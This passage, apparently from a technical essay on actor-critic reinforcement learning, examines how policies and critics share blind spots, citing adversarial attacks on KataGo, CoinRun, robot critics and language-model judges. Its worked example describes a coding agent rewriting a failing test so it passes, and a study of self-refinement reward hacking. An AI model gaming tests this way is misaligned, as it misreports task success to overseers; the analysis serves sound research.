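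The training levels were consistent with rewards for touching coins, for reaching walls and for moving right. Both networks could therefore learn to track something other than the coin, and not necessarily the same thing, even though they shared the same experience. If training had continued with the permeable wall, the critic's falling prediction beyond the wall would have given further steps to the right a negative advantage, at least at low settings of λ, and pushed the agent back toward the wall. That would have made the actor more like the critic without training either to value the coin.

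More levels of the same kind would not have helped much, because the coin had been at the end of all 100,000 training levels. When 2% of training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent missed the coin far less often at test time, and larger shares helped more. A related experiment needed more variety. An agent trained to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze kept relying on the location until the cheese could appear across quite a large region.

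### Positions that self-play left out

One might expect a superhuman program such as KataGo to have fewer such gaps than the CoinRun agents, which were small networks. The network that guides KataGo's search has two outputs, or heads. The policy head proposes moves, and the value head acts as a critic by estimating the chance of winning. As KataGo plays against itself, the policy head learns to imitate the moves the search selects, and the value head learns to predict who wins.

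In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The opponents could query KataGo's network about any position but could not read its weights. They still played Go badly enough that human amateurs beat them easily.

The first opponent won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules it was using. The opponent trained with 0.13% of KataGo's computing budget and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. In 247 of 250 sampled games, KataGo's policy head proposed a pass that lost the game. After KataGo's final move in each of the 250 games, its value head put its chance of winning above 99.5%. On average, KataGo's predicted margin was a win by about 135 points when it was one move away from losing by 86.

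The opponent's own value head predicted a 98.6% win rate in these games, and the opponent won 98.8% of them. The opponent used KataGo's network design, so a network of this kind can learn to evaluate the positions correctly. Wang and colleagues conjecture that KataGo's value head failed because the games were very different from its self-play games. The opponent's accurate predictions strongly support this, since the opponent had trained on games like these.

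A hand-written rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early defeated this opponent completely. Wang and colleagues then repeated the attack against the repaired program and found a more serious weakness. The new opponent lures KataGo into forming a large group of stones that loops around and connects to itself. It then surrounds and captures the loop. KataGo typically predicted victory with more than 99% confidence for most of the game, and its confidence often fell sharply only one move before the capture. In one game analysed by a Go expert, KataGo could have saved the loop as late as move 189, with moves that a player with a few months' experience might have found.

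Looking further ahead reduced the problem but did not remove it. The opponent won 95.7% of games when the repaired KataGo examined about 4,000 positions per move. Against the ordinary version, it won 82% of games at a million positions per move and 72% at ten million. Search uses the value head to evaluate the positions where it stops, so it has the same blind spot unless it looks far enough ahead to reach the capture. KataGo found a winning move in eight of ten decisive positions after examining 500,000 positions, having misplayed all ten after examining 1,600. In five harder positions, it still chose a losing move after examining a billion.

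David Wu, who created KataGo, suggests that the network may miscount the liberties of groups that form a loop. Liberties are the empty points next to a group, and the network has to count them to judge whether the group is safe. A convolutional network passes information between neighbouring points, and it may add up liberties as it goes along a chain of stones. This works for groups that branch like a tree, but around a loop it may count the same liberties repeatedly. Wu estimates that fewer than 0.1% of games contain large loops that are not already safe for other reasons, so a better method of counting would hardly improve the network's training loss. One piece of evidence for this account is that breaking the loop by changing a single stone can alter the network's evaluation dramatically while leaving the true situation almost the same.

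Self-play makes these loops harder to learn about than their rarity alone would. KataGo can learn that a loop is in danger only if one side attacks it and succeeds. But both sides use the same network, which rates the loop as safe, so neither has much reason to attack. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) suggest that playing only against an opponent with identical strength and reasoning discourages such exploration. Other Go programs trained by self-play have the same weakness. The opponent trained against KataGo also beat Leela Zero in 6.1% of games and ELF OpenGo in 3.5%, although it had never trained against either. A Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team learned the method from game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

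### How well retraining worked

From December 2022, Wu started about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions with loops. By May 2023, the original opponent won none of its 50 games against a version that examined only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the opponent further against the updated KataGo, and it began to win again, still by capturing loops. Tseng and colleagues continued the tests with later versions of KataGo and two other defences.

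| KataGo version | Opponent | Positions KataGo examined per move | Opponent's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022, before retraining | Original loop attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023, retrained on loops | Loop attack after further training | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, retrained on loops | Loop attack after further training | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, retrained on loops | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
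| May 2024, retrained on loops and gifts | Loop attack with a larger loop | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Opponent from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Newly trained opponent | 512 | 81% |
| Different network design | Loop attack after further training | 65,536 | 78% |

In the nine-round defence, Tseng and colleagues alternately trained an opponent to beat KataGo and KataGo to beat the opponent. Each new version of KataGo learned to beat the latest opponent in more than 95% of games when it examined 256 positions per move, and it could still beat the earlier ones. But a new opponent, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended program, won by capturing a loop of a slightly different shape. Retraining did increase the computing power needed for attacks, and this opponent's win rate fell to 4% when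 KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues still concluded, in the version published in April 2025, that no defence withstood attacks that adapted to it.

These results complicate the explanation that KataGo lacked experience with loops. To a human, the various loops look much alike, and someone who understands one can handle the others. KataGo trained on many examples of loops that had been missing from self-play, but it generalised poorly from them and still misjudged variants. Wu notes that loops can appear in an enormous number of different tactical situations, so each opponent probably finds only one or two of many flaws.

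The gift attack shows that a blind spot can also form around something common. KataGo gives away two stones, predicting that it can capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. Wu found in the network's raw outputs that both heads missed the danger, which was only two or three moves ahead. The predictions did not change when he changed the rule. He suspects that the network had trained on similar shapes in many ordinary games where the rule made no difference. Similarly, the coin's position in CoinRun was uninformative during training.

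Tseng and colleagues trained a vision transformer, which does not rely on convolutions, from scratch by self-play until it could beat professionals. The loop attack still worked, so convolutions cannot be the sole cause. The remaining candidates are self-play and a more general weakness of deep learning. KataGo has since added support for transformers, which are now generally stronger than its older networks for the same amount of computation, but Tseng and colleagues' result is a reason not to expect a change of architecture alone to remove the vulnerability.

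The Go results are the best evidence that a superhuman policy and its critic can miss the same mistake, but they do not isolate shared experience as the cause. KataGo's policy and value heads share most of their network, and the policy head learns from a search that depends on the value head, so an error in one easily passes to the other. PPO does not link its actor and critic through search. KataGo also reached these positions because an adversary had searched for them. An agent without an adversary may seldom reach its worst blind spots, but it may also be slow to discover them.

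*Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026), a study of agents for the digital card game *Legends of Code and Magic*, suggests that playing strength is still a poor guide to such weaknesses. Agents closely matched in direct play were 28 points apart against a learner trained to find their weaknesses. The result comes from one training run per defence and concerns the agents' play, not the accuracy of their value networks.

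### Robot critics that had seen only success

A critic can also miss failures because its developers left them out of the training data. In *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff* (June 2026), Sudhakar, Liang and colleagues trained critics to guide robot arms. The robot's policy learns by imitating successful human demonstrations. At run time, it proposes several movements, and a video model predicts what each would lead to. The critic, a vision-language model, compares the predicted images in pairs and picks the movement that shows the most progress. This critic is not trained alongside the policy through reinforcement learning, but its training data can leave out failures, as the policy's does.

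Sudhakar and colleagues used two kinds of image pairs as training data. In the first kind, both images came from one successful attempt, and the later image counted as showing more progress. In the second, the images came from the same moment in a successful and a failed attempt that shared a starting position, and the image from the successful attempt counted as showing more progress. They trained one critic on both kinds of pairs and another on only the first kind.

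On eight simulated kitchen tasks, the critic trained on both successes and failures was right about 93.6% of all test pairs, against 88.6% for the critic trained only on successes. Training only on successes caused a larger drop, of 26%, in accuracy on pairs that compared a success with a failure, which are the comparisons a robot most needs when it is about to make a mistake. The overall drop was smaller because the test set also included pairs from successful attempts.

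The training data may explain this. In a successful attempt, later images always show more progress, so a critic can do well by tracking how far the arm is through its usual motions. In a failed attempt, the arm may make almost the same motions with the gripper a millimetre out of place. Progress and motion therefore differ only in failed attempts, while in successful ones they go together, much as the coin and the end of the level did in CoinRun.

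General knowledge did not make up for the missing failures. Gemini 3, without any special training, was right about 54.7% of the kitchen pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Sudhakar and colleagues suggest that published robot videos mostly show successes. They argue that a critic needs to learn from the failures of the particular policy it will guide, because policies fail in different ways. Choosing movements with the critic trained on both kinds of pairs raised the robots' success rate by 11% on average in real-world tasks and 5.9% in simulation.

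A PPO critic usually trains on such failures automatically, since it learns from every attempt in the batch, including those scored 0. Developers lose this benefit if they train or pretrain the critic only on successful attempts. Even a complete record of a policy's attempts contains only the failures it has already had, so a critic trained on that record can still overrate a position like KataGo's loops until someone finds a way to reach it.

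## Shared blind spots that come from shared networks, models and rewards

Some errors shared by a policy and its critic would remain even with more varied experience, because the two may share most of their layers, may start as copies of one language model, and almost always learn from the same reward.

### One network with two heads

In many agents that learn from images, the policy and the critic are a single network until the last layer. A stack of layers, called the trunk or encoder, turns the image o into a list of numbers, the features φ(o). One small output layer, or head, turns the features into action probabilities, and another turns them into a value prediction. Training minimises a weighted sum of two losses,

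L = L_policy + c · L_value

and the gradients of both flow back into the trunk. Each loss therefore changes the features that the other head has to use.

A shared trunk can give the policy and the critic the same blind spot. If the trunk produces the same features for two different images, each head must give the same output for both. For example, a game might contain sound ladders, which always hold, and cracked ladders, which always break. If the trunk does not register the cracks and 90% of ladders are sound, the policy climbs all of them and the critic predicts a 0.9 chance of success each time. Training the heads further cannot help until the trunk learns to tell the ladders apart. A critic with its own layers might detect the cracks even if the policy did not. However, a shared trunk does not force the heads to agree, since the CoinRun actor and critic shared their convolutional layers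 and still learned different goals.

Sharing a network also helps the policy. Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, explain that when an agent learns from images, the policy's gradients are sparse and noisy, while the value loss supplies denser and steadier ones. The policy therefore depends on the critic's loss to learn useful features. But the two losses can interfere with each other. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), features become good for predicting value but poor for choosing actions when the critic's loss dominates. When the actor's loss dominates, the critic may become inaccurate and destabilise training. *DNA* (2022) adds that the policy should learn from much larger batches than the critic because the policy's gradient is much noisier.

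### What happened when researchers separated the networks

Most of the evidence comes from Procgen, a set of 16 video games, including CoinRun, with levels generated by a program. In *Phasic Policy Gradient*, Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues (2020) tried to keep the useful features without the interference. Their method trains the policy and the critic as separate networks, pausing periodically to train the policy network to predict values too, while penalizing changes to its choice of actions. It learned faster than a well-tuned PPO in nearly every game. The policy needed only one pass over each batch, whereas the critic's side of training benefited from about six extra passes.

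Cobbe and colleagues also tried the same schedule with one network. They blocked the value gradient from reaching the shared layers while the policy was learning, and let it through during the pauses. This version did almost as well as two networks, so most of the gain came from applying the two losses to the shared layers at different times. They measured only game scores, which don't show whether the critic still missed the policy's mistakes.

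Raileanu and Fergus describe how an accurate critic can make a policy worse when the two share a trunk. In the game Ninja, two levels begin with nearly the same scene, and the agent should go right in both. But a standard agent needs 24 steps to finish one and 50 for the other. With a reward of 10 at the end and a discount factor of 0.999, the starting values are about 9.76 and 9.51. Nothing relevant in the first image reveals the length of the level, so the critic can get both values right only by memorising irrelevant details such as the background colour. In a shared network, the policy may also rely on those details and then fail on new levels.

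One piece of evidence for this comes from PPO agents trained on between 200 and 10,000 levels. Agents trained on more levels scored better on new ones and had larger value errors in training. This correlation is weak evidence, because adding levels makes memorising harder and generalising easier whether or not the heads share a trunk. A more convincing comparison, on four games, used separate policy and value networks. A policy network that also learned to predict advantages did better than one that also learned to predict values. The critic in the better version still memorised the length of the levels, but its features no longer reached the policy.

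Good scores do not require separate weights. In *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Moon, Lee and Song (2022) returned to a single network and updated the critic less often, with more data each time. While the policy learns, a penalty limits changes in the critic's predictions. The table gives their results, with PPO's average score set to 100. The figures for training levels come from the paper's supplementary material.

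| Method | Arrangement | Training levels | New levels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | One network, both losses at once | 100 | 100 |
| Raileanu and Fergus's basic method | Two networks, policy network also predicts advantages | 104 | 137 |
| Phasic Policy Gradient | Two networks, policy network periodically learns values | 137 | 160 |
| Delayed critic | One network, critic updated less often | 149 | 185 |

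Raileanu and Fergus had reported the two middle methods in the opposite order, with scores on new levels of 162 for their own method and 152 for Phasic Policy Gradient. Moon and colleagues used the same settings for every game and found that reproducing the earlier scores required settings that varied by game.

Moon and colleagues examined the critic itself by measuring whether an update that improves its prediction for one state also improves its predictions for others. Such shared improvement became less common as the number of training levels rose from 1 to 200, which suggests that the critic was memorising. Delaying the critic's updates reduced the problem in most games. They also compared the critic's predictions at the start of training levels with the returns the agent then obtained. The delayed critic underestimated returns early in training and became accurate later in most games.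 These comparisons average over starting positions, so they do not show whether the critic erred where the policy did.

In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) measured what each network encodes using mutual information, which is how much one can learn about a quantity from a network's features. When they gave PPO separate networks, the actor's features carried 20% less information about which training level the agent was in than the shared features had, and the critic's carried 35% more. Compared with the shared features, information about which action the agent had just taken was 23% higher in the actor and 48% lower in the critic. The separate networks also outperformed a shared network with four times as many parameters. This conflicts with an earlier result by Cobbe and colleagues, in which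 fully separate networks made no progress on many of the games. Differences in implementation may explain the conflict.

These measurements are the best reason to think that separation reduces shared blind spots, because two networks that encode different things have more opportunity to make different mistakes. But Garcin and colleagues also found that separate networks still influence each other. When they trained the critic to represent differences in value more strongly, the images that the policy collected carried more information about value. The actor extracted about the same fraction of that information as before, so the critic had changed the data rather than how the actor processed it. Networks with separate weights therefore still share experience that the critic helps to shape.

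### One critic for many environments

A critic can also be wrong because it covers several environments at once. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with an easy and a hard environment that look the same to the critic and occur equally often. The better and worse actions earn 1 and 0.9 in the easy environment, and 0.2 and 0 in the hard one. Once the policy mostly picks the better action, the critic predicts about 0.6, the average of 1 and 0.2. The worse action in the easy environment then gets an advantage of 0.9 − 0.6 = +0.3, and the better action in the hard one gets 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4.

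These errors cancel on average, as the baseline theorem requires, but individual updates still push the policy the wrong way and slow its learning. Liu and colleagues address this by giving only the critic the environment's identity. On new Procgen levels, a critic with one head per training level raised the average normalised score by 40.8%. In a simpler task, sending every sample to the same head removed the benefit, so the extra heads alone were not the cause. In a simulated walking task, learning was much slower with a separate value network for each environment than with one encoder and many heads. Performance collapsed when the actor was given the environment's identity.

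These results agree with Raileanu and Fergus's. Information about the particular level helps the critic predict returns but harms a policy that comes to depend on it.

Liu and colleagues came closer than the others to measuring errors that affect the policy, because they tracked how far the critic shifted the advantages in each environment. But the shift is the same for both actions, so the critic still ranks 1 above 0.9, and the shift is not a shared blind spot as defined earlier. None of these studies compared the critic's errors with the policy's mistakes state by state. A direct test would train shared and separate versions, find states where fresh continuations show that another action would have been better, and count how often each critic missed this.

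### Starting from the same language model

Language-model critics usually have their own weights, but these start as a copy of an existing model's weights. In *Le Critique* (2026), the critic starts as a copy of the policy's base model with a new, randomly initialised value head, and trains for 20 steps before reinforcement learning begins. Other developers copy the reward model, which already outputs a single number. OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, and the *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) describes the same choice.

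A policy and critic that start from the same base model could share its misconceptions. Suppose the base model has learned the false rule √(a + b) = √a + √b. The policy may use the rule in a solution, and the critic's prediction may not fall at that step because the critic has the same error. Fine-tuning can correct this, but only if the false step appears often enough in attempts that the checker marks wrong.

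Developers have compared starting points for the critic mainly by how well training went. In the InternLM2 team's test, a critic copied from the reward model had larger errors for the first few iterations than one copied from the supervised model. After about 20 iterations, the reward-model copy had consistently lower errors and the policy earned more reward. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) found that both choices led to similar results. The shrinking answers in Yuan and colleagues' work showed that a reward-model copy can do serious harm when responses are long. These comparisons do not show whether either critic tended to miss the same errors as the policy.

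### Evidence from language models as judges

Direct measurements of correlated errors come from studies of language models that answer questions or judge answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. The average was 60% across 71 models on a leaderboard with four-option questions, compared with 33% for random guessing among the wrong options. Across 349 models on another leaderboard, it was 42%, compared with 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they had neither in common. Random guessing is a low baseline, because some questions have one especially tempting wrong answer or a mistake in the answer key, and either would make unrelated models agree.

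Such agreement distorts the scores given by a judge that marks answers using its own knowledge. In a hypothetical case, a judge and the model it marks each get 70% of four-option questions right, and the judge accepts any answer that matches its own. If their errors are independent, both are right on 49% of questions and choose the same wrong answer on another 3%, so the measured accuracy is 52%. If they fail on the same questions and choose the same wrong answer on 60% of those, the judge accepts the 70% that are right plus 18% that are wrong, and the measured accuracy is 88%. Kim and colleagues found a corresponding pattern in real models, with judges overstating the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, and understating that of stronger ones.

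Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that corrects for accuracy, because two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree often even if their errors are unrelated. It is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracies. A κ of 0 means no more agreement than this, and 1 means complete agreement. The calculation uses the probabilities that the models give to each option, so it also registers whether they make the same wrong choice with similar confidence.

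Goel and colleagues had 9 judges mark 39 models and found that the judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. After controlling for the models' accuracy, they still found a correlation between similarity and marks of 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as 71% correct and Llama-3.1-70B as 67% correct, although Llama scored 51% on the multiple-choice version of the test and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

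Similarity also mattered when one model was trained on another's answers. In 12 pairs of a small supervisor and a larger student, the student gained more on tasks where the two made different errors. Across 130 models, errors became more alike as accuracy rose, even between models from different developers. All these models are much weaker than current ones. Goel and colleagues also say their correlations do not establish a cause. To do that, they would need a way to make a model less similar without making it less capable.

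### One model as author and judge

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) let errors build up over five rounds of editing. One copy of GPT-3.5 edited 23 human-written college application essays, while another scored each draft and suggested changes. Neither copy's weights changed. People with a background in the humanities scored the same drafts using the same rubric.

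The judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. The exception was grammar and punctuation, where both kept rising. Pan and colleagues suggest that the author and judge exploited the same misreadings of the rubric because they were the same model.

Identical weights were not enough to produce the inflation in Pan and colleagues' experiment, and a shared conversation appears to have been necessary. A separate copy of GPT-3.5 that saw each essay without the earlier conversation gave scores close to the human ones. The gap between judge and human scores also became statistically insignificant when the author and judge saw different numbers of earlier drafts. Pan and colleagues never paired two different models, so the experiment cannot show how much sharing a model contributed. GPT-4 inflated its scores less than GPT-3.5 did.

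Applying the evidence from these judges to critics is an inference, because a critic, unlike a judge, trains on the real outcomes of the policy's attempts. If the policy uses the false square-root rule a thousand times and the checker rejects the answers, the critic can learn to lower its prediction at that step. Correlated errors should therefore matter most early in training and in rare situations, where the critic still depends on what it inherited from the base model. *S3AC* reports that the new value head, with only 2,048 parameters, accounted for more than 99% of the squared size of the critic's gradient during its first ten updates. The inherited layers contributed little to the gradient at first, so early predictions plausibly rest largely on the base model's representation of a solution.

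Developers can make the two networks less alike without using a different base model. *Le Critique* found that value functions could do better than subtracting the average reward when they had useful information that the policy lacked. For example, a critic that sees the correct answer might detect a false step that the policy would miss. *S3AC* pretrained one critic on attempts by policies of different strengths and another on attempts by the initial policy alone. The critic with broader data predicted returns better early in training, but the gap narrowed as the other learned from new attempts. Both methods give the critic information that could expose an error inherited from the base model, though neither paper tested for one. Adding more critics copied from the same model may help less, because averaging their predictions doesn't remove an error they all share.

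### A correct critic of a flawed reward

A critic that accurately predicts a hackable reward gives a high value to states from which the policy will hack that reward. This happens even if the critic has its own layers, a different base model and unlimited data.

Write the training reward as r = r* + h, where r* is the reward the designers intended and h is the extra reward that comes from a flaw. Expected returns add up in the same way, so for any policy

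V(s) = V*(s) + H(s)

where V* is the expected intended return and H is the expected return from the flaw. The advantage splits in the same way, into a part for doing the task and a part for exploiting the flaw.

Suppose a coding agent must fix a bug and receives a reward of 1 if the tests pass. It first opens either the source code or the test file, with equal probability. If it opens the source code, it attempts a real fix, which succeeds 20% of the time. If it opens the test file, half the time it attempts a real fix, with the same 20% chance of success, and half the time it rewrites the failing test so that it always passes.

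The chance that the tests pass is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 after the agent opens the test file, and 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4 at the start. The chance that the agent really repairs the bug is 0.15 at the start, 0.10 after it opens the test file and 0 after it rewrites the test. The table shows an attempt in which the agent cheats, assuming γ = 1 and a critic that predicts the reward perfectly.

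| Step | Critic's prediction before the step | Part of the advantage from real repairs | Part from the flaw | Advantage at λ = 0 | Advantage at λ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opens the test file | 0.40 | −0.05 | +0.25 | +0.20 | +0.60 |
| Rewrites the failing test | 0.60 | −0.10 | +0.50 | +0.40 | +0.40 |
| Submits | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At λ = 0, the critic gives the most credit to the rewriting, which is the cheat itself, and some to opening the file, which made the cheat possible. These numbers are all correct for the reward as written. Raising λ to 1 removes the critic's influence on the average update, but the update then depends on the hacked outcome. A critic-free method such as GRPO does no better. With a large group of attempts, it would give every step of this attempt an advantage of about +1.22, including the harmless act of submitting.

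A good critic may speed up the learning of a hack, because it assigns credit to the steps that lead to the reward. Once the agent cheats on almost every attempt, the critic predicts a value of about 1 at the start. If the agent then opens the source code to make an honest attempt, its chance of success is 20%, so that action has an advantage of about −0.8. Training now discourages the behaviour that the designers wanted, even though the critic's predictions are correct.

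By the designers' standard, this is the most complete kind of shared blind spot. Once the agent has opened the test file, attempting a real repair is worth 0.2 more than rewriting the test, but the critic's estimate for it is 0.8 lower. Comparing the critic with Monte Carlo estimates of the training reward would not expose this error, because the two would match. Someone would have to check whether the bug was still there to find it.

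As Shan and colleagues argue, a critic used only as a baseline adds no flaw to the objective. However, it cannot correct a flaw already in the reward.

The sources of shared error can also coincide. In training from human feedback, the critic often starts as a copy of the learned model that supplies the reward. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), a guide to training a model to write summaries, describes the trained critic as acting like a reward model that scores every token. If the reward model overrates flattery, the critic will learn to predict a high score as soon as an answer begins to flatter. A critic copied from another model would start out different but would still learn to predict the same scores.

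The critic's predictions could still help people find the flaw. In the example, the prediction jumps from 0.6 to 1 when the agent rewrites the test, so a reviewer reading a long attempt would know where to look. Real breakthroughs also produce such jumps, so the reviewer needs to judge the work without relying on the training reward.

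## Whether further training corrects the critic

Further training should correct many of the critic's errors. If the critic overrates a state, the policy moves toward that state and collects the real reward there, which provides the data to correct the estimate. This is the main reply to the worry about critic exploitation. It is strong for overestimates of states that the policy keeps visiting, but it covers few other errors.

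### Why overestimates fade and underestimates last

Suppose the critic predicts 0.9 for a state that is worth 0.4. After each visit, it moves its prediction a tenth of the way toward the return it observed. On average, the error after n visits is

0.5 × 0.9ⁿ

An overestimate of 0.5 that shrinks by a tenth with each visit falls to 0.30 after five visits, 0.17 after ten, and below 0.05 after 22. *DisCor* (Kumar, Gupta and Levine, 2020) calls this kind of correction "corrective feedback". *Human-centric Dialog Training via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) treats overestimation as a built-in incentive to explore, because it leads a program to try the actions whose values are least certain.

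An underestimate of the same size can persist indefinitely. Suppose actions A and B are again worth 0.6 and 0.4, and a program always picks the action with the higher estimate. If A's estimate is correct and B's is 0.9, the program picks B nine times, which lowers B's estimate to 0.594, and then returns to A. If B's estimate is correct and A's is 0.1, A would also need nine visits to overtake B, but the program never picks A, so its estimate stays at 0.1. Even if the program tries A at random once in every 100 attempts, the correction takes about 900 attempts.

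PPO shows the same asymmetry in a milder form. Its policy samples tokens at random, so an underrated token still has some chance of being written. With λ below 1, however, a low prediction reduces the token's advantage, so the policy writes it less often and the critic gets fewer examples of what follows. At λ = 1, the real outcome raises the token's advantage whenever the policy writes it.

When the scorer is fixed, overestimates are more dangerous than underestimates. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) proves that in best-of-N selection, the rate at which a process reward model accepts wrong steps limits how good the chosen solution can be, however many candidates there are. Rejecting correct steps mainly increases the number of candidates needed. A critic that keeps training corrects its overestimates without intervention but tends to keep its underestimates.

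In the earlier example of the bug-fixing agent, further training should therefore correct the critic's error on the memory leak. The agent keeps patching at once and fails 70% of the time, so the critic's prediction falls from 0.8 toward 0.3. The agent can then learn to reproduce the bug first, provided it still sometimes does so. The critic's error on the timing fault remains, because the critic underrates an option that the agent almost never tries. Its error on the fault in an unfamiliar programming language also remains until such faults appear in training. Further training is thus better at correcting critic exploitation than shared blind spots, because exploitation requires visits to the overrated states, while blind spots often come from a lack of visits.

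### Situations outside the training data

On a fixed dataset, the policy can't gather new data to correct the critic's extrapolation errors, and *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) warns that the results can be catastrophic. In the dialogue study, a chatbot trained by ordinary Q-learning on recorded conversations began to use unrealistic language that was not in the recordings. Learning by acting reduces this problem, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out that it can be unsafe because the agent explores.

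Byrnes expects an agent to grow familiar with new situations as it meets them, but he explained in a 2025 online discussion that this applies to agents that never stop learning. Suppose such an agent values having a certain button pressed, and it watches a video of someone pressing the button. No reward follows, so the critic learns not to expect reward from such videos. Byrnes made exceptions for irreversible actions and for situations that the agent deliberately avoids exploring.

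One of his examples shows how the second exception can arise. A woman who has always liked jazz puts some on while she is depressed, gets no pleasure from it, turns it off and probably won't try again. Her estimate was too high for her present state, and listening once corrected it. But if she later recovers, the new estimate will be too low, and it will keep her from playing the jazz that would correct it.

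Byrnes contrasted these agents with language models, which less often learn continuously. When developers release a language model trained with PPO, they normally release only the policy and stop updating it. If the policy then encounters a situation that the critic overrated, it may repeat the same mistake for every user. No critic learns from the mistake unless the developers collect such cases and train again. A commenter in the same discussion expected this kind of patching to work in every case that developers try, but to fail when they encounter one they have not tried.

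### Outcomes that do not reach the critic

Visits do little to correct the critic unless it learns how they turned out. Suppose a shortcut earns an agent 1 point per use but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of deleting a database, which loses 2,000 points. Each use then loses about 1 point on average. After 500 uses, there is still a 61% chance that no database has been deleted, in which case the critic has been trained only on good results. It will learn from a deletion only after the database is gone.

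Bootstrapping can also prevent the critic from learning the actual outcome. Suppose training cuts off every attempt at state Y and uses the critic's prediction for Y in place of the unknown ending. Y's true value is 0.4, but the critic predicts 0.9. The prediction for the preceding state, X, starts at the correct value of 0.4. Each visit moves it toward 0.9, and after 22 visits it is too high by 0.45.

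Kumar and colleagues found that this happens even when no attempt is cut off. Their simplest example is a tree with seven states, in which every attempt starts at the root and ends at one of four leaves, where the agent receives its reward. The agent visits the root every time but each leaf less often, so the leaves' values are the slowest to become accurate. Meanwhile, the critic keeps using those wrong values to update the states above them. The neural network adds to the error because it treats similar states alike, so an update at one state can spoil a correct value at another.

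To rule out a lack of exploration, *DisCor* gave Q-learning every possible transition in some small test problems and weighted each one by how often the current policy would have encountered it. The error fell quickly at first but then settled well above zero, although the network could have represented a better solution. For long periods, the error tended to grow in states that were visited more often. When the same learner was trained on true values instead, more visits reduced the error. The paper's proposed method gives more weight to examples whose targets are probably accurate, and its final success rate on a set of robot tasks was 50% higher than SAC's.

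This evidence concerns Q-learning and similar methods. A critic whose own targets use λ = 1 learns from the final mark and does not have the problem. This is another argument for the setting that Yuan and colleagues chose.

### What the critic is able to represent

Further training cannot correct some of a critic's errors. For example, the critic that could not distinguish cracked ladders from sound ones will keep predicting about 0.9 for both, no matter how many falls it is trained on.

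A critic can, however, be wrong without misleading the policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a compatibility condition from an analysis that Vijay Konda and John Tsitsiklis published in 2000. In its simplest form, the critic predicts action values from the policy's own gradient terms:

Q̂(s, a) = w · ∇θ log π(a | s)

If the critic's weights w minimise the squared error, the remaining error is uncorrelated with the gradient term, so it does not affect the average policy update.

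With A and B equally likely, the gradient term is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. The best w is 0.2, so the critic predicts 0.1 for A and −0.1 for B. Both predictions are too low by 0.5, but the average update is 0.05, the same as with real returns, because it depends only on the difference between the two values, which the critic predicts correctly. Critics for language models predict the value of a state from the features of a large network and are not built to meet this condition, so their remaining errors can favour particular actions.

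### Whether the critic can keep up

Even a critic that can represent every correction may learn too slowly, because the policy changes while the critic is learning about it. Konda and Tsitsiklis analysed this race by giving the two learners different step sizes, αₙ for the actor and βₙ for the critic at update n. Both shrink over time, and the actor's shrinks faster:

αₙ / βₙ → 0

*A Concentration Bound for Two-Timescale Actor-Critic Algorithm* (2026) explains that the actor changes so slowly compared with the critic that the critic can learn the values of a nearly constant actor, and the critic has in effect already converged each time the actor changes. Konda and Tsitsiklis proved that, given this separation and the compatibility condition, the gradient of the policy's expected return goes to zero.

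This guarantee is weaker than it may seem. A gradient of zero means only that small changes to the policy bring no improvement, so the policy may still be poor. The push toward an action is proportional to how often the policy takes it, so a policy that has almost abandoned a good option can have a gradient close to zero. Training can therefore converge while the policy and the critic share a blind spot.

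Without enough separation between the learning speeds of the policy and the critic, the critic can keep overestimating the value. Suppose the policy is getting worse at one kind of problem, so that the true value falls by 0.01 with each policy update, and the critic then closes a tenth of the gap between its prediction and the true value. The prediction settles at 0.09 above the true value for as long as the decline continues. With two critic updates for each policy update, the ratio that Hou and colleagues use, the overestimate settles at about 0.04. Slowing the policy by half would have a similar effect.

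In practice, developers rarely follow the theory. *Finite-time analysis of single-timescale actor-critic* (2022) notes that the two step sizes shrink together in the most practical form of the method, which makes the method harder to analyse. *Actor-Critic or Critic-Actor?* (2022) proves that a method with the speeds reversed also converges, so a faster critic isn't strictly necessary. In grid-world experiments, the reversed method did as well as the usual arrangement or slightly better. The bound from 2026 gives a minimum probability that the policy will enter a safe region by a certain time and stay there, but it assumes that the critic is a linear function of fixed features. None of these results applies directly to a critic with billions of parameters.

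### Frozen and updated evaluators compared

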